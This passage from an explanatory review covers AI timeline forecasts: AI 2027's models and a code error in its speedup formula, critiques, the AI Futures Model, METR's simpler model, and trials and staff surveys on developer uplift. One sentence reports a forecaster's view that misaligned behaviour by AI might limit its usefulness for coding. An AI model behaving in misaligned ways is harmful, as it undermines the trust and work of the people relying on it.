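FutureSearch expected the price of running a given level of AI to fall about tenfold a year, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic used Epoch AI's figure of fiftyfold. A later correction by Lifland also supports a longer estimate for this gap. He had reasoned about speed and cost when he should have reasoned about speed and the number of copies. If a speedup of 30 is worth 30² copies, an SC needs the equivalent of 30 × 30², or 27,000, times the parallel labour. His corrected method gave about 9 months using one of his two data sources and about 22 using the other, compared with his original 6.9 and FutureSearch's 13.5.

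FutureSearch also allowed more time for unforeseen problems, the most likely being coordination among many agents working on one project. Six months after AI 2027 appeared, its forecasters looked at whether companies were investing in the research speedup. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *AI 2027, 6 Months Later*, they found that only Anthropic focused strongly on coding agents for internal research, while the other companies prioritized consumer products.

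### How the speedup enters the simulation

The gaps are measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace, so the simulation converts them into calendar time. Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022–2024 had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster. He expected algorithms to improve 5–60% faster than in 2024 with the AI that saturates RE-Bench, and Lifland roughly agreed. For a superhuman coder, Jurkovic's median software multiplier was 5.5, with an 80% interval from 2 to 20, and Lifland's was 8.5, with an interval from 2.5 to 40.

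Between these points, the multiplier was supposed to rise smoothly. If m₀ is the multiplier at the start, m₁ the multiplier at the SC, and x the fraction of the distance already covered, the intended formula was

m(x) = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × [(m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1)]^x

This makes the gain over human-only research, m − 1, grow by a constant percentage for each unit of progress. The code left out the subtraction and addition of 1, and computed m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^x instead. The two formulas agree at both ends but not in between. With a multiplier of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the SC, they give:

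| Distance covered | Intended multiplier | Multiplier in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 3.06 |
| 75% | 3.55 | 5.10 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The simulation assumed that algorithms and computing power each accounted for half of AI progress in 2024, and that AI speeds up only the algorithmic half. The overall pace is therefore (m + 1)/2, or 4.75 at the SC. With these multipliers, the 42.5 months in Lifland's column take about 28 calendar months under the intended formula and 22 under the one in the code. The error affects slower runs more because they have more months to compress. Lifland and Jurkovic, who disclosed the error in December 2025, estimated that it changed the median by about 9 months.

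Even with the correct formula, AI's help shortens this first stage by about a third. Most of the saving comes near the end, because the multiplier doesn't reach 2 until the AI has covered more than half the distance to the SC. For most of the stage, research therefore still runs at close to the human pace.

### Where the multipliers came from

The estimates of 5.5 and 8.5 drew on the companion takeoff forecast, in which Kokotajlo and Lifland derived a software multiplier of 5 from a hundredfold speedup in coding. They did this by asking what a company could do if it could write code almost instantly but its experiments still took time to run.

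The largest gain came from how the company allocates its chips. Today, a team that has a fifth of the company's chips could not make good use of all of them, because they would sit idle while the team wrote code. If coding takes no time, the company can give every chip to its most valuable project and run that project about five times as fast for a while. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this flexibility would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They added factors of 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments, 1.2 to 2 for wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs, and 1.1 to 1.5 for more elaborate experiments. They also included a factor of 0.8 to 1 because copies of one AI would share blind spots. The product was 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

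For the Superhuman AI Researcher, the same kind of breakdown gave a speedup of 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected this as too high, acknowledged that it also gave reason to doubt their estimate for the SC, and relied on surveys instead. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Researchers who think thirty times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought, so their research goes 30 × 0.22, or about 7, times as fast. Having thirty times as many researchers multiplied this by 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplied it by another 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland then reduced the result to 26 to account for lack of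 diversity.

A second calculation started from a survey of five current or former employees of leading companies, who estimated that thirty copies of everyone, each working thirty times as fast, would speed up overall AI progress about fivefold. Doubling this to count only algorithmic progress, and multiplying by 2.5 for talent, gave 24, so Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 25. The two results are less independent than they appear, because both use the same factor of 2.5. Eight friends of the authors, who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, gave a median estimate that a company of its best researchers would be 6.25 times as fast as a company of its median ones, and 2.5 is the square root of that.

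Beyond the best humans, the forecast extrapolates. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is, by definition, twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, measured in doublings. The friends attributed a factor of 3.25 to research taste alone, and two such steps multiply research speed by about 10. A further factor of 8 gives artificial superintelligence (ASI):

| Milestone | Software multiplier | Human-pace years to the next milestone | Median date, given an SC in March 2027 |
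|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 4 | March 2027 |
| SAR | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The 19 years come from a rule for diminishing returns, in which every doubling of accumulated research brings an equal improvement in ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed it would take ten years' worth of research to automate a median researcher and five more to match the best, which multiplies accumulated research by 1.5. The step to a SIAR needs twice as many doublings, so it multiplies accumulated research by 1.5², from 15 years' worth to almost 34, an increase of about 19.

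The forecast also includes a version of the new-paradigm branch. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that an SC would fall short of a full researcher for a scientific reason, such as an architecture that learns from too little of its data. They judged that human researchers would need about five years to solve such a problem, with an 80% interval from 2 to 15. If the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 during that work, as in their simulation, what would take humans five years takes six months, and what would take them fifteen takes a year and a half. They based the five-year estimate on past barriers of this sort, which had taken years but not decades, and cited game-playing AI, which went from AlphaGo to the far more data-efficient EfficientZero in about six years. None of the surveys behind the multipliers covered whether producing scientific ideas would speed up as much as the rest of research.

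### The May 2025 revision

A month after publication, Lifland revised both methods, partly on suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. His median for the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and for the gaps method from December 2028 to March 2030. He estimated the effect of each change separately, in months, so the effects don't add up exactly to the total:

| Change | Time-horizon method | Gaps method |
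|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | +13 | +8 |
| Shrinking doublings more likely to begin at longer horizons | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about the share of progress due to algorithms | +3 | +2 |
| Raising that share from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of growth in research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of growth in compute | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shrink | +1 | +1 |
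| Overall | +18 | +15 |

The largest correction in either method came from dropping the assumption that a lasting speedup in research produces an equally lasting speedup in progress. This reduced the benefit of automated research without changing the modeled AI capabilities.

Lifland's appendix also compares runs with and without the software multiplier. He concluded that the multiplier is important in both methods, but that doublings getting shorter for other reasons matters much more in the time-horizon method. For the original gaps method, an outside critic ran Lifland's code with the multiplier switched off and found that the median moved four years later, to about the end of 2032. The most likely year barely moved, because the quickest runs leave little time for AI's help to accumulate. The effect on the median is also larger than the medians of the individual gaps suggest, partly because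 AI's help can save more months in slow runs. The simulation also halves the pace of human-driven progress from about 2028 or 2029, when growth in investment and staff becomes hard to sustain, and runs that are already slow lose more time as a result.

### titotal's critique and the reply

A computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the simulations in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025). He objected mainly that they looked more empirical than they were.

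His most striking example was the curve with shrinking doubling times. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by then whatever its starting value. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still peaked in 2026, with a median of 2035. Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability that doubling times shrink, since the argument for shrinking is strongest for long tasks. This is reasonable, but it means the result depends more on the forecaster's judgement about the curve than on the measured horizon.

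The data also did not determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's eleven data points. They were almost indistinguishable over the past, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite time horizon while the other was still at a few months. Using six curves, each defensible on some reading of the data, he got dates for the superhuman coder ranging from 2026 to never.

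He also ran the speedup formula backwards in time, and it implied that AI progress was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, far more than Jurkovic's own estimate of 3–30%. The missing subtraction explains much of the difference. The formula in the code lets the multiplier fall below 1 in the past, which would mean AI had slowed research down, while the intended formula approaches 1 but never falls below it. His test had revealed a symptom of this error six months before the authors identified it. By his account, the May revision still contained the original equation, so the revised dates probably included the error too.

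For the gaps method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, and it predicted saturation in 2026. The simulation drew the saturation date from intervals the forecasters chose themselves, rather than from this fit. Lifland's interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The fit also depended on an assumed maximum score of about 2. When titotal estimated the maximum from the data instead, the curve levelled off near the scores AI already had, a result he didn't believe.

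Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They conceded that a graph they had shared widely did not show a typical path of their model, and they withdrew one argument for shrinking doubling times, based on the delay between training a model and releasing it. They agreed that the text should have explained how the RE-Bench dates came about and that even the "exponential" case speeds up once AI helps with research. They also thought it plausible that the method should not include RE-Bench at all.

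They did not accept that a forecast should leave out factors that lack data. Lifland defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement, and considered the model the least bad one available. He said that even without shrinking doubling times, it gave more than a 10% chance of an SC by the end of 2027, and that the revised version as a whole gave 25–40%. He first wrote that the critique would not move his median much, then changed this to say it plausibly would. In the discussion that followed, he agreed that "the level of free parameters is a reason to distrust our forecasts". *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a third-party review, welcomed the challenge but found that titotal in several places demanded too close a match to past data.

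Few of the critique's objections concern what happens once an SC exists, so the critique weakens the two-stage argument's estimate of when stage one ends more than its claim that AI will speed up stage two. The wait for a missing insight depends largely on when stage one ends.

### Grading AI 2027 against events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It concluded that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaged over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo considered a worse indicator. Most of the qualitative predictions, such as coding agents that work like employees but remain unreliable, were on schedule.

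Results differed widely between categories. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model that reached the superhuman coder on the scenario's schedule. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as on the mistaken graph that titotal had questioned.

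AI's effect on research speed, the measure closest to the second stage, was well behind AI 2027, in which AI makes algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. This category scored only 17%. AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high because METR had not yet published an experiment in which AI tools slowed developers down. Its new estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the beginning of the year. In a comment on Second Thoughts, a member of the group attributed most of the low score to the revised starting estimate rather than to slow growth during the year. The score is therefore poor evidence about how fast AI's contribution was rising.

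If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that AI 2027 places within 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. When they made this estimate, the group had already replaced the 2025 simulations with a new model, and Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, while Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In July 2026 they added that newer data put the pace at about 75%, and in November the AI Futures Project titled an update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

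## The AI Futures Model and its simpler rivals

The 2025 simulations stopped at the superhuman coder, and a separate forecast covered later progress. In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced both with a single model, which uses the same equations for the whole period from today's coding agents to superintelligence. The model has the same kind of feedback loop as the growth models, but AI contributes to research through two separate skills, coding and research taste.

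### Automating coding

To predict when the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive, the group first estimated how much effective compute it would take. They ran the model without AI speeding up research to work out how METR's time horizons had grown with effective compute, then extended that relationship to the horizon they thought an AC would need. In December, Kokotajlo's median for this horizon was three years of work, and Lifland's was about 125 years. Because the trend depends on effective compute rather than calendar time, the AC arrives later if companies buy fewer chips, and sooner if AI speeds up research.

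Before the AC arrives, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute and levels off at 105%, so it passes 100% at a definite point, which is when the AC arrives. If the limit were exactly 100%, humans would always do some of the coding better, which the group considers unrealistic. Until the AC arrives, the tasks AI can't do limit total coding output, as in Davidson's model. Extra coders also bring diminishing returns, so in the model a hundredfold increase in coding labour raises coding speed only tenfold.

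### How coding, taste and compute combine

Faster coding lets a company run more experiments, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable. The model combines them in one formula:

R = T × [α(K^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, T is research taste, K is experiment compute and L is coding speed, all relative to a company with today's chips and no help from AI. The bracketed part, with its exponent, is the rate of experiments. It has the same form as the production function in the growth models, except that the exponent of 0.65 gives diminishing returns to extra chips. The group's median for ρ is about −0.155, which makes coding and compute mild complements. The group's 90% interval for the ceiling on what faster coding alone can achieve is 2 to 201.

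The model assumes that the best human researcher's taste gets 3.7 times as much out of an experiment as the median researcher's. AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and T is the average over the whole team, so the early gains are small. An AI with the taste of a median researcher replaces the weaker half of the team, which raises the average by only 12%. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which gives the whole team the taste of its best member, multiplies the average by 3.4.

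With a ceiling of 20, the middle of the group's interval on a logarithmic scale, α is about 0.63 and the formula gives:

| Coding speed | Experiment compute | AI's research taste | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Too poor to help | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1 | Median researcher | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1 | Too poor to help | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1 | Best researcher | 13 |
| 100 | 10 | Best researcher | 41 |

In the first four rows, research effort equals the software multiplier. In the last row, the extra chips would have given the company 2.5 times as much research even without AI, so the multiplier is about 16.5. The multiplier is higher than in the row above because fast coders achieve more with more machines.

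Coding a hundred times faster gives a multiplier of 3.9, not far from the 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed for the superhuman coder in AI 2027. But the result depends heavily on the ceiling. The same speedup gives a multiplier of 1.4 if the ceiling is 2, and 8.8 if it is 201. Combining the hundredfold coding speedup with the best researcher's taste gives a multiplier of 13, about half of AI 2027's figure for the SAR.

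When the group built the model, nobody had measured AI's research taste directly. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested 20 models on eight open-ended research tasks. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent implemented them for every model, so differences in coding ability didn't affect the score. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that the best human expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much experiment compute to reach the same result. The multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. With Kokotajlo's December parameters, the AI Futures Model predicted that AI wouldn't match a median researcher's taste until around May 2030.

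The result shortens stage two by less than these figures suggest. A saving in compute helps less than an equal gain in T, because compute is only one input to experiments. In the formula above, 2.3 times the compute produces only about 1.4 times the research effort. When Sherburn measured the models by their final scores instead, progress had not sped up. The two measures can differ when extra compute adds little to the score, because a slightly better result then corresponds to a large saving in compute. The test also gave every model its research problem, so it did not measure skill at choosing problems, which may matter more for finding a missing insight.

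### When better taste feeds on itself

In the simulations, getting from SAR to superintelligence takes from a few months to many years, and some runs stall until the company gets more chips. The fastest runs usually include what the group calls a taste-only singularity, in which improving taste makes each doubling of research speed take less time than the last, even without more compute or better coding.

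When the efficiency of algorithms doubles, AI's taste doubles m times, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^m. But the easiest ideas are gone, so the same effort yields growth that is slower by a factor of 2^β. Growth speeds up overall if m is greater than β. Ignoring the physical limits on how good an AI can become, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

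With Lifland's median parameters, m was 0.248 and β was 0.315, so each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last. He was very uncertain about both, and m was greater than β in 38% of simulations. In 17%, the doublings shortened at least as quickly as in the AI 2027 model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. The group estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures.

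In August 2026, AI Futures Project revised these estimates after seeing early results from a taste evaluation by P-Zero Research. Lifland raised his median from 2.1 to 2.3 for the rate at which AI's taste improves, and from 3.7 to 4 for the advantage of the best researcher over the median one. If β is unchanged, this raises m to about 0.29, still below the threshold. Kokotajlo's values of 3 and 4 would give an m of about 0.38, above the threshold. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who built the model together, therefore disagree about whether a self-sustaining acceleration is the typical outcome.

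If m is below β, progress continues, because compute still grows and coding still improves a little. Lifland's simulations had a median of about five years from AC to superintelligence. His own estimate was two years, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. The August version added a delay, so better algorithms help only once the company has trained a new model with them. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

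The model converts research ability into general ability only roughly. Tadepalli (2026) objected in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the model treats the step from a SAR to an AI that matches top experts in virtually every field as one more research milestone. People who expect a long wait often think this step depends on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. If they are right, the speedup in AI research is weak evidence of how soon general ability will arrive.

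### Why the superhuman coder moved back five years

With Lifland's median parameters, the AI 2027 time-horizon model put the superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027, and the AI Futures Model put it in December 2031. The group divided the difference of about five years as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the SC | 2 years |
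| Slower growth of the company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute as a separate input | 1 year |

The comparison assumes that in both models, each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. If the doubling time is constant in the old model, that model gives September 2028 and the difference shrinks to 3.25 years.

Very little of the delay came from new observations of AI. Time horizons had grown more slowly than the old median parameters implied, which added about 0.6 years. The two years attributed to weaker help from AI arose because the original model ignored diminishing returns and its software multiplier rose too quickly between the start and the SC. The missing subtraction in the code caused about half of the multiplier error. The rest came from assuming that AI halfway to the SC would already provide half the final speedup on a logarithmic scale.

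These corrections mainly affect T, the length of stage one in the basic formula. But in the simulations, T is also linked to the speed of the takeoff that follows. In runs that reach the SC in 2027, the chance that doublings shorten faster than in AI 2027 is 35%, twice as high as in all runs. This is partly because the same parameters make automation more effective before and after the SC. Kokotajlo was unsure about the link, because if automation comes late, companies will already have built up huge amounts of compute, which could make the takeoff extremely fast.

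### METR's model with eight parameters

Kwa studied the AI Futures Model closely and found its 33 parameters made it hard to understand. In February 2026 he presented a smaller model, with eight parameters, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He built it in about 15 hours and made several deliberately cautious assumptions. In this model, AI never automates all of AI research, research taste is not a separate skill, and there is no time horizon.

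Kwa objected most to the role of the time horizon. One parameter in the AI Futures Model determines how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last, and changing it can move the AC from 2028 to 2049. He doubted that anyone could estimate it precisely, because it is unclear what a horizon of several years means. Kokotajlo had found a similar sensitivity. With his own parameters, the AC moved from 2029 to 2034 when he replaced the accelerating trend with a constant one, and back to 2030 when he also used the faster doubling time of recent years.

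Kwa's model has two equations:

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × [log(CS) − log E])

S is the efficiency of algorithms and S′ is its rate of growth. L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As in Davidson's model, people move to the tasks AI can't do, so each of those gets L/(1 − f) labour. AI does its own tasks so quickly that they never delay research. In the second equation, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly further progress automates the rest.

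Kwa chose the values mostly from other models and by asking around. Kwa assumed that in January 2026 AI could do between a quarter and half of the tasks, and that algorithms were becoming five times as efficient each year. Compute is assumed to grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute, with 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2.

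A rough estimate of the date uses the middle of these ranges, where AI starts with 37.5% of the tasks automated and 1/v is 2.85. Reaching 99% then requires about two million times the effective compute of January 2026. At the initial growth rate of 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), that would take 5.7 years, until the autumn of 2031. Diminishing returns and slower growth of compute delay the date, but automation speeds up progress. Kwa's simulations gave a median in 2032.

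AI's help contributes little to this result. The exponent on labour, α, is about 0.21 in the middle of Kwa's ranges, so with 99% of tasks automated, the software multiplier is 100^0.21, or about 2.6. Across his ranges it runs from 1.6 to 5. Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 would give about 12.6, but it applies to researchers who work faster, whereas Kwa's model treats automation as putting more people on each remaining task. In most of his runs, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, mainly because compute grows so much. A forecaster can therefore expect almost complete automation in the early 2030s without expecting a large software multiplier then.

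The date depends mostly on v and on β, which measures how much harder algorithms become to improve. Kwa let β range from 0.3, near the AI Futures Model's median of 0.315, to 1. A β of 0.9 moves the date only to 2034, and the date passes 2036 only if β is high and automation is very slow. The division between labour and compute has little effect on the date, because both grow quickly. Kwa could not test the model on earlier years, since AI automated hardly any research before 2025.

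From this and similar experiments, he concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows AI down or progress hits a wall. He defined a wall as growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030, with no breakthrough in architecture and nothing new for companies to scale up that would be worth it. This exception covers much of the new-paradigm branch. The agreement between Kwa's model and the larger one is reassuring about how they calculate the effects of automation, but both assume that more effective compute keeps producing more automation, so comparing them doesn't test whether current methods can produce superhuman AI researchers.

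### Extrapolating the speedup of engineers

Kwa thought that forecasters could estimate AI's help to researchers more precisely than the meaning of a very long time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved in the same direction. Their simplest model has three inputs: today's coding uplift, how quickly it is growing, and the uplift at which the AC arrives. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the gain, which is uplift minus 1. If the gain doubles every d months, an uplift of u₀ today reaches the AC's uplift, U, after

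d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u₀ − 1)] months.

Kokotajlo's medians, which he based on staff surveys, an experiment and a private estimate, were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the AC. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
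|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 1.5 | 5.25 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months | 4.25 | 42 | March 2030 |
| AC needs an uplift of 10 | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

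The doubling time has the strongest effect, because the wait is proportional to it. A doubling time twice as long adds 21 months, while halving today's gain from 1 to 0.5 adds only one doubling, or 5 months. But the evidence about today's uplift varies so much that it leads to an even wider range of dates. An uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, and the fourfold average from Anthropic's staff survey give dates more than two and a half years apart.

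The date depends least on the uplift required for the AC. Changing that requirement by a factor of three moves the date by only about nine months, which is a large advantage over using time horizons. The full AI Futures Model reaches the AC at an uplift of 32, but the group considered this slightly too high because the model leaves out the possibility that AI does some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

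A constant doubling time is also a simplification. In the full model, the gain grows roughly exponentially at first, then faster as the AC approaches. Its growth also responds to changes in compute, staff and AI's help with research. The group therefore used today's uplift and its growth rate to set the full model's automation curve, then used that curve to find the effective compute needed for an AC.

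They added a version based on the annual revenue of the leading AI company, which had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed revenue growth would soon slow from tenfold a year to between five- and sevenfold, and guessed how much a company with an AC would earn. The final forecast combines the versions based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, with the most weight on uplift.

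With Kokotajlo's inputs, the three versions gave almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. AI Futures Project acknowledged that the forecasters might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results first. All three versions use the same projections of compute, staff and algorithmic progress, and differ only in how much effective compute they require for the AC, so their agreement doesn't test whether those projections are right.

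### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The model's output is not the same as what its authors believe. In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explained that Lifland's median for the AC was about a year and a half later than the model's. For AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, it was a year and a half earlier. The personal medians for the AC moved as follows:

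| | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 80% interval in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 – April 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 – October 2070 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 – January 2050 |

The AI Futures Project made the April revision mainly because agentic coding had improved faster than expected. METR had updated its time-horizon measurements, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Impressed by Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he required for an AC from three years to one, although no measurement had established what horizon an AC needs. This change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six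 months at his new doubling time.

The August revision changed the method more than the dates. Kokotajlo moved the full model's result one month earlier because events were running at about 75% of AI 2027's pace, and that pace would put the AC in mid-2027. Lifland again chose a later date than the model's, to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. In his first forecast, Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%. He thought AI's poor judgement or misaligned behaviour might start to limit its usefulness for coding even as its technical skill kept improving.

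In August the group also clarified that its dates assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, without governments or companies slowing it down. Its earlier forecasts were unclear about this, so the medians in the table are not strictly comparable.

These forecasts have moved in both directions before. Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top experts was 2050 in early 2020, 2027 by the end of 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the SAR to 2027 after estimating that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's August model had put the chance of that speedup at less than 4%.

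## Experiments and staff surveys on developer speed

Forecasts that extrapolate coding uplift depend on estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers today. Estimates published in 2026 range from 1.04x to about 12x. Some of the spread is real, since Anthropic's staff use better models than the volunteers in a public experiment, but much of it comes from how the speedup is measured. Researchers can time people with and without AI, ask them how much faster they are with it, or count what they produce.

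### METR's two trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported METR's first randomized trial. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, so the AI tasks weren't systematically easier. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

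Tasks took 19% longer with AI, a coding uplift of 0.84. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20%. That belief corresponds to an uplift of 1.25, so they overestimated the uplift by a factor of about 1.5.

The measured slowdown is now out of date, since it describes tools from February to June 2025. One participant, who works on the code of the forum LessWrong, wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that the models had become strikingly more capable since then. This developer could believe that AI had been a hindrance at the time, but found it much harder to believe of the newer models. The gap between measured and perceived speed still matters because it is the main reason to distrust surveys. The gap may be smaller among people who use AI all day, since Kwa attributes part of it to inexperience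 with the tools.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of 1.22, and the new ones took 4% less, an uplift of 1.04. Both confidence intervals include a small slowdown, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

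METR thinks the true speedup is larger than it measured, because developers had begun to avoid working without AI. Some refused to take part for this reason. Of those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

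The choice of which tasks to submit can greatly change the measured speedup. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, a speedup of 2.8. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial would show no speedup. But 2.8 would exaggerate AI's usefulness if nobody would have spent 20 hours on either of the other two tasks without it.

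Timekeeping had also become unreliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concluded that the data were only very weak evidence of how much the speedup had grown since early 2025, and that the estimates were probably a lower bound.

Trials of this kind get harder to run as AI improves. According to Kwa, a randomized trial of the current uplift was no longer feasible by July 2026 because developers preferred working with AI. METR has considered running shorter trials, paying developers more, and having the experimenters choose the tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join.

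### What Anthropic's staff report

A survey doesn't require anyone to give up AI. Anthropic has published several in its system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, and elsewhere:

| Date | Respondents | Models | Self-reported productivity (1 = no gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Claude models of the time | 1.5 |
| Late 2025 | Fewer than 20 power users | Opus 4.5 | Median 2, mean over 3 |
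| February 2026 | 16 | Opus 4.6 | Mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
| April 2026 | About 130 | Mythos Preview | Geometric mean about 4 |
| Autumn 2026 | Informal reports | Unreleased models | About 12 |

Staff whom Anthropic recruited for its August 2025 survey, through internal channels and direct approaches, said they used Claude in 60% of their work. The forum commenter wunan relayed the figures for Opus 4.5, along with a suspicion that they were inflated. Cotra reported the figure of 12 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She found it close to the tenfold labour uplift she had inferred from the pace of progress in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

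The small surveys are noisy. The mean fell from over 3 for Opus 4.5 to 2.5 for Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.6 is the newer model. With 16 respondents, one person can change the mean considerably. If only one person gave the top answer of 8, the mean without them would be about 2.15. The April survey used a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very high answers.

Lifland and colleagues interpret Anthropic's surveys as showing that coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain (uplift minus 1) would then have grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. They lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date. The raw doubling time is sensitive to the first value, and would be 2.7 months over the same seven months if the series started at the August 2025 value of 1.5. An increase from 4 in April to 12 in early November implies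 a doubling time of a little under four months, but the figure of 12 comes from an informal report rather than a survey.

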